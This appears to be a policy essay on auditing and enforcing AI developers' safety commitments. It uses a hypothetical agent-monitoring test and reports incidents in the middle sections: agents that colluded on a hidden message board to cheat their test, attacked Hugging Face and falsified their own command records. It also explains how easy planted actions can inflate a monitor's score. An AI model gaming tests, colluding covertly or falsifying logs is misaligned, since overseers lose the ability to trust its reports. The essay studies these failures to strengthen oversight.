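To hide the breach, the company would have to lie in the second paragraph, and probably in the third or fourth as well. The engineer who knows about the 88 could then show an attorney general a specific false statement. The sixth paragraph is meant for cases like Scrushy's. A chief executive who has said they read the test report cannot easily claim later that nobody showed it to them.

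The third paragraph covers abandoned tests so that the company can't run the test a dozen times and report only the best score. The duty to correct matters because people will rely on the page after July. If the company finds in August that agents also acted without approval in May, leaving the statement unchanged would mislead them.

### What a score of 95 can hide

A truthful attestation can still give a false impression if the test is easy. Suppose the monitoring catches 99% of obvious unauthorised actions, such as sending a password file to an unknown server, but only 60% of disguised ones. The expected score then depends on the mix:

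$$72 \times 0.99 + 28 \times 0.60 \approx 88, \qquad 90 \times 0.99 + 10 \times 0.60 \approx 95.$$

The company could go from failing to passing by replacing 18 disguised actions with obvious ones, without improving the monitoring. An evaluator should therefore choose the actions, or at least set the mix of disguised and obvious ones before anyone sees a result.

The promise also sets no limit on false alarms. Monitoring that flagged everything the agents did would catch 100 of 100, but staff would soon ignore it. The promise leaves unclear whether an alert counts if it arrives after the agent has sent the file.

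Even a fair test leaves some doubt, because 100 trials is a small number. At a score of 95 the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, using a method suited to scores near 100% (the Wilson interval), runs from about 89% to 98%. Catching 950 of 1,000 would narrow it to roughly 93.5% to 96%. A pass therefore doesn't show that the monitoring catches 95% of such actions in general. The 88 is much easier to interpret, since monitoring that really caught 95% would score 88 or lower less than once in 200 tests.

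Some conditions have no settled measurement. On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that included an estimate of its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. Both choices are defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the task as asked but may still have shown considerable skill.

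Suppose a developer had promised extra supervision for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Under one scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below the limit, and under another it would exceed it more than tenfold. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the developer had kept its promise. The promise would need to specify both the limit and the scoring rule in advance.

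An auditor will also struggle to judge whether a company kept a vague commitment, even when the auditor can report what the company did. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

### Self-attestation, review and audit

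People use "audit" for checks that differ greatly in what the outsider gets to see.

| Check | Evidence | Would it reveal the 88? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company's own statement | Only if the signatory is honest and well informed |
| Review of a company report | The report and whatever supporting material the company supplies | Perhaps, if the reviewer notices that a test result is missing or asks for it |
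| Audit with access | Logs, settings, test records and interviews with staff | Probably, if the auditor can choose what to examine |

METR says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It worked under confidentiality agreements, lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

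BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that voluntary government testing of new models lets the government and developers exchange information, but that accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and a way to judge conduct against stated commitments. A month-long evaluation of the invented company would not audit its promise unless the evaluator compared the approval setting with that promise.

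### When outsiders must review Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a report. Otherwise, the company's policy requires a full outside review only of reports that cover a model Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research, and only if the public version is redacted so heavily that a reader could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions go that far.

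It is unclear whether Anthropic's November announcement that it had crossed the threshold satisfies the first condition, because a rule about a particular model is hard to apply to a finding about the company's research as a whole.

The terms of a full review are fairly strong. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

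About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. At the invented company, such a reviewer should notice that no outside evaluator had confirmed the score. The reviewer might not ask whether the planted actions were hard enough, because Anthropic limits this check to procedure.

GovAI criticized the February version of the policy because the reports still relied largely on the company's own account and the conditions for independent review were narrow. The criticism was fair, though in April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request reviews, and it has invited more scrutiny than the rules require. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, concluding that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly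 on a small survey of how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in any important field. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published a second review covering the planned changes. Someone reading only the company's report could hardly have done this useful work. But the review could not delay anything, and it appeared about three months after the report.

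Self-reporting can also reveal failures of supervision. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the August edition, discusses a case where unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. An attestation about supervision should list such exceptions.

### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face led to a deeper investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and ended with about 1,300, plus 1.2 million entries from a hidden message board that the agents had set up. They also spoke in some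 depth with nine researchers. The extra visits led them to revise their report substantially, so a two-day investigation would have given the public a poorer account.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, used the board to look for ways to cheat on their test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort and seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of their own command records. The fakes the investigators noticed were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who checks an attestation against logs must therefore ask whether the agents could have changed the logs.

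The investigators disclosed large limits on their work. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of the same model had joined the attack, and they warned that it had made errors and might have misled them. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them were out of scope. None of the questions covered whether the company had followed its own safety policy.

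OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI claimed that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself.

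The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. This could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted lawmakers to consider compulsory investigations after serious incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Compulsory investigations would help most with the questions a company excludes, because a company that invites its investigators can decide what they investigate.

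Some officials had already lost patience with voluntary disclosure. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details of the attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that frontier AI companies give evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which says the evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If the invented company had such an evaluator, the evaluator's job would include comparing the approval setting with the public promise.

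Continuing access could reveal things that a test of the finished product would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is still right. For example, a test of the invented company's model would not show who had turned off human approval.

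Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge. It named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

OpenAI has done less so far. On 16 November it signed agreements for embedded work with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. It called this work a first phase, so it may still extend the access later.

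Companies that signed the accord on 29 September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary and broadly worded. A company might satisfy it by hiring specialists to test a model's knowledge of biology, even if nobody examined how the company supervised its agents. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

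### Independence, money and redaction

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. This second objection seems stronger than the one about social ties. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that those ties have not stopped it from speaking out, but Anthropic could still end its access.

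METR did not take payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. In August it reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it would still have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing its partner.

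Evaluators also need staff to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If they are, an auditor who interviews them may never hear about the 88, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

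Developers have good reasons to protect some information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a researcher's access key for AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, and it tightened its security rules afterward, but an evaluator with full access to several developers would be an attractive target.

Readers can't easily tell a necessary redaction from a convenient one. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not disclose. They said it had not, apart from redactions they marked, such as some details of how the main model was trained. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta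 and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also assesses Anthropic's redactions, which METR judged after seeing an unredacted report. Such statements still require readers to trust the evaluator's judgement, but give them something besides the company's own to rely on.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Legislators have started to take some of these choices away from developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of AI developers. A legal duty to have an audit is harder to abandon than a pledge, but its value depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor must check and how much of the result becomes public. If the auditor only had to confirm that the invented company had a policy and a testing procedure, the company could pass with the approval rule switched off.

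An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That defence could persuade companies to accept scrutiny voluntarily, but a weak certificate could leave injured people worse off than no certificate. If the invented company had been certified on a test with 90 obvious planted actions and 10 disguised ones, it might use its result of 95 to defeat a claim by someone harmed by a disguised action.

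California's AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct to it. Registration would make it easier to identify an auditor with a record of careless work. A state would also need technical standards, because registration would not establish how many disguised actions an auditor should include in a test.

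### When an auditor reports a failure

Suppose an auditor finds the 88 in July and reports that the invented company broke its promise. The report doesn't oblige the company to restore human approval, but it can strengthen other claims:

- A customer whose contract contains the promise has evidence of a breach.
- If the promise is in the company's SB 53 framework, the attorney general has evidence of a violation.
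- If the company leaves a false attestation online after reading the report, it can no longer call the statement an honest mistake.
- Directors who receive the report have a warning that they cannot ignore in good faith.

Financial auditors have more leverage. Under US securities law, an auditor who finds a probable illegal act at a public company must tell the company's management and audit committee. If the act materially affects the accounts and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board does not, the auditor must send its report to the SEC, even if it resigns. A public company also needs an acceptable audit opinion to meet its reporting duties. An AI evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has no comparable duty to go to a regulator, and the company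 can keep selling its agents after a bad report.

Publicity may still change what a company does. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, five days before the company announced that it had met the automated-research threshold. The review may have contributed to the announcement, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might come soon.

The hypothetical company could give an audit more force by agreeing to the consequences beforehand. Its contract with the auditor could restore human approval automatically after a failed test and let the auditor publish the score and date within five days without the company's consent. It could also forbid the company from ending the auditor's access over a bad result. The company might have good reason to dispute a finding, so the contract should keep human approval in place until the company and the auditor settle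 the dispute.

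## Do enforceable promises lead developers to promise less?

A company that promises to restore human approval after a failed test takes on a burden it could avoid by not promising. Some people who write safety policies therefore think commitments do more good when nobody can enforce them.

### The case for leaving commitments unenforceable

Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause from Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains why he personally supports the change. He argues that AI changes quickly and that a rigid commitment can "leave you bound to things that aren't actually good for safety". For example, the old policy's security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its network. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that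 it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

A rigid rule can also distort the tests it depends on. Crossing a higher threshold had such serious consequences under the old pledge that Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. The invented company could face similar pressure. If a score of 94 meant losing months of sales, its staff would have a reason to argue that one of the missed actions wasn't really unauthorised.

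Karnofsky also believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. He thinks voluntary policies work anyway, because people don't want to miss a goal their company has announced. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together to stop users from tricking models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He says embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews gave staff enough incentive.

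Voluntary policies also let companies try out safeguards before legislators require them. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before US regulators made them compulsory. AI laws have followed a similar path so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that US state bills that mirrored industry practice had become law by June 2026, while the most demanding ones had failed. This supports the claim that voluntary practice makes legislation easier to pass, but it doesn't show that the practices are good enough, since companies are most likely to adopt the least burdensome ones.

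### The case for making them enforceable

The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that, under competition, a commitment controlled by the company "can become negotiable precisely when it is most needed". A promise to require human approval is easy to keep while no customer wants unsupervised agents, but becomes harder to keep once rivals start selling them. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition among its reasons. He allows that the change may have been justified.

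The people at risk often have no say. A customer who dislikes the risk can ask for a lower price or buy another product, but a hospital whose network the agents can reach can do neither. Without the test results, it also cannot estimate the risk. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls this domination, meaning that a developer can interfere in people's lives and they have no practical way to challenge it. The paper rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on this point, though the rating is one analyst's judgement. Wildeford adds that the aviation industry had decades to learn from its accidents, whereas some AI accidents might be too severe to learn from.

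Unenforceable promises can also mislead people who take them seriously. One critic replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, although the policy always allowed revisions.

His arguments are stronger against locking in a promise for years than against enforcing it while it is in effect. They justify replacing a bad test, but not lifting the approval rule at a score of 88 while the website still lists 95 as the threshold. The harder problem is that a company that expected to be held to 95 might never have published the number.

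### The disclosure dilemma in numbers

Suppose the invented company expects its precise promise to earn an extra $10 million a year from cautious customers. A vague promise to keep human approval "as appropriate" would earn an extra $6 million, and making no promise would earn nothing extra. Each year there is a 20% chance that the company breaks the precise promise and someone proves it. With the vague promise, the chance is only 4%, because a breach is so hard to prove. The company could also spend $3 million a year on better monitoring and internal checks, which would cut the chance of a proven breach of the precise promise from 20% to 2%.

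If a proven breach costs $F$ million, the expected annual gain from the precise promise is $10 - 0.20F$ million without the extra care and $7 - 0.02F$ million with it. The expected annual gain from the vague promise is $6 - 0.04F$ million.

| Cost of a proven breach | Precise promise | Precise promise with extra care | Vague promise | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9.8 million | $7.0 million | $6.0 million | 0 |
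| $10 million | $8.0 million | $6.8 million | $5.6 million | 0 |
| $50 million | 0 | $6.0 million | $4.0 million | 0 |
| $200 million | −$30.0 million | $3.0 million | −$2.0 million | 0 |

If the company could not take extra care, it would prefer the precise promise if a breach cost less than $25 million, the vague one if it cost between $25 million and $150 million, and no promise if it cost more. In this disclosure dilemma, a penalty meant to protect a promise can lead the company not to make it.

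If the company can take extra care for $3 million, it does best to spend the money and keep the precise promise once a breach costs more than about $17 million. But if the extra care cost $8 million, the company would again move to vague wording and then to silence. Heavy penalties are therefore most likely to discourage promises that are expensive to keep.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, as in the first row. On these figures, that is too little to make the company word its promises more vaguely or act more carefully. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that cost $500 million to train, that would be up to $50 million. The sales figures are invented, and a real company might fear bad publicity or private lawsuits more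 than a fine.

### A duty to publish specific conditions

SB 53 requires developers to make a statement but still allows it to be vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could say it does "essentially nothing" about a risk.

A stricter law could require each developer to state which actions need human approval, what score would end that requirement, and who confirms the score. The invented company could set the score at 60 instead of 95, so the law would not guarantee a strong promise. But customers could compare 60 with a rival's 95, and an attorney general could prove a breach of either. If the people at risk are not customers, the law would probably also need to set a minimum score.

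In 2009, eight US federal agencies took this approach with banks, issuing a model privacy notice with fixed questions, such as whether a bank shares customers' data for marketing and whether customers can limit it. Cranor, Leon and Ur (2016) used software to analyse 6,191 financial institutions' notices. They found large differences between similar institutions, and found that some institutions denied customers a choice the law required. Fixed questions would make AI policies easier to compare too, but the answers would be harder to check than a bank's. A bank knows whether it shares data, while a monitoring score depends on how someone designed the test.

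### Have safety frameworks become vaguer since SB 53?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share was 78% in revisions before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 72% afterwards. Zhu also counted 121 new commitments in the six later revisions and 52 in the six earlier ones, although 57 of the 121 came from Meta.

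These figures show no sign that SB 53 made developers promise less, but they are a weak test. They cover only six revisions on each side, partly from different companies, and developers could anticipate the law in 2025. AI models also did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu.

Some developers had loosened their wording before SB 53 applied. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025. That September, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for accelerated AI research. Fear of penalties under SB 53 may explain little of this, since the companies were weakening promises that no court had enforced.

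Precise promises without penalties weren't reliable either. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes xAI's August 2025 rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding.

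The best evidence for the dilemma is Anthropic's decision to write a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the voluntary policy has more detail. This fits the numerical example's prediction for cases where a breach has serious consequences for the developer. But Zhu found that in February 2026 Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. Zhu groups such moves with weakened commitments, though this one may have made the commitments legally enforceable.

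### Privacy policies and environmental claims

Websites became more likely to disclose how they handled personal data after the FTC began to police privacy promises. In the FTC's 1998 survey of about 1,400 commercial sites, only 14% disclosed anything about it. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case that year, and by 2000 the figure was 88% in a new random sample. Congress was also considering privacy laws at the time, so the surveys do not isolate the effect of enforcement.

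The later record is less encouraging. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) examined more than a million policies from about 130,000 websites over two decades. The policies had doubled in length and become harder to read, and they often failed to mention common tracking technologies. The study had no comparison group free from FTC enforcement, so it cannot show that enforcement caused this. California has also required commercial websites that collect its residents' data to post a policy since 2004. Privacy policies are a fairly good comparison for SB 53, which also requires publication without demanding precision. They are a weaker comparison for autonomy commitments, which set conditions for future decisions, because they mostly describe current practice.

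Environmental claims provide clearer examples of companies staying silent. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies, and nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure the effect of lawsuits.

Canada came closer to a natural experiment. In June 2024 it began requiring companies to back environmental claims about their business with an internationally recognised method, and set penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website within days. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the new rules. That November, the government proposed removing parts of the law because some companies were slowing or reversing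 their environmental efforts.

These cases suggest that large penalties and an unclear standard can quickly silence companies. Some of the deleted claims may have been misleading, in which case the public lost little. The comparison with AI is also limited, because Canadian companies had to prove their claims were sound by a method the law did not specify. SB 53 requires developers only to do what they wrote, and large developers must write something.

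### Middle designs

A developer could fix the core of a promise and leave the details adjustable. Anthropic's policy has a small core of this kind, a promise to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. GovAI thought the company could have added more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. The invented company could fix the rule that human approval stays until an outsider confirms the result of a published test, while leaving the score and the planted actions open to revision. It would then need someone else's consent to lower the score. Otherwise, it could reduce the score from 95 to 60 and leave the core with little effect. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. AI has no such board yet, so the evaluator might have to approve changes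 to the test.

Another option is to let developers tighten a safeguard immediately but require 30 days' notice before they loosen one. This would be better than SB 53's rule, which lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it. A software firm that relied on human approval could use the month to switch its own controls back on. The developer would lose a month when loosening was the right decision, which seems a modest drawback.

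The notice should also list what changed. Zhu found that developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and that the share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). For one Anthropic revision, a marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two of them unclear. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every changed commitment and the direction of each change. This would take little effort, and it gives developers little reason to promise less because they could still change any commitment.

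A third design lets a company depart from its promise if it publishes its reasons the same day, so that only an unexplained departure is a breach. British listed companies have followed a similar "comply or explain" system since the 1990s. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 of these companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. The invented company should therefore have to publish the 88 itself along with its argument that tired reviewers are no safer. Karnofsky offers some support for this design. He says that when colleagues considered changing a safeguard, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

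Finally, a commitment could become binding once rivals accept it. Anthropic already promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. GovAI notes that the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals adopt strong ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's retreat can lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic also admits that a developer often can't tell what its rivals are doing.

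A trigger that everyone can see would avoid much of that uncertainty. For example, the invented promise could become enforceable once four of five named developers have signed the same text. The text would set the score at 95, and the score would not fall if one of them later left. No company would be bound alone, though the agreement would still need to comply with competition law. Treaties often work this way, but they can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to cover 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and took more than seven years to come into force. Until the fourth developer signed, the invented company could still lift its approval rule at 88 without breaking the shared agreement.
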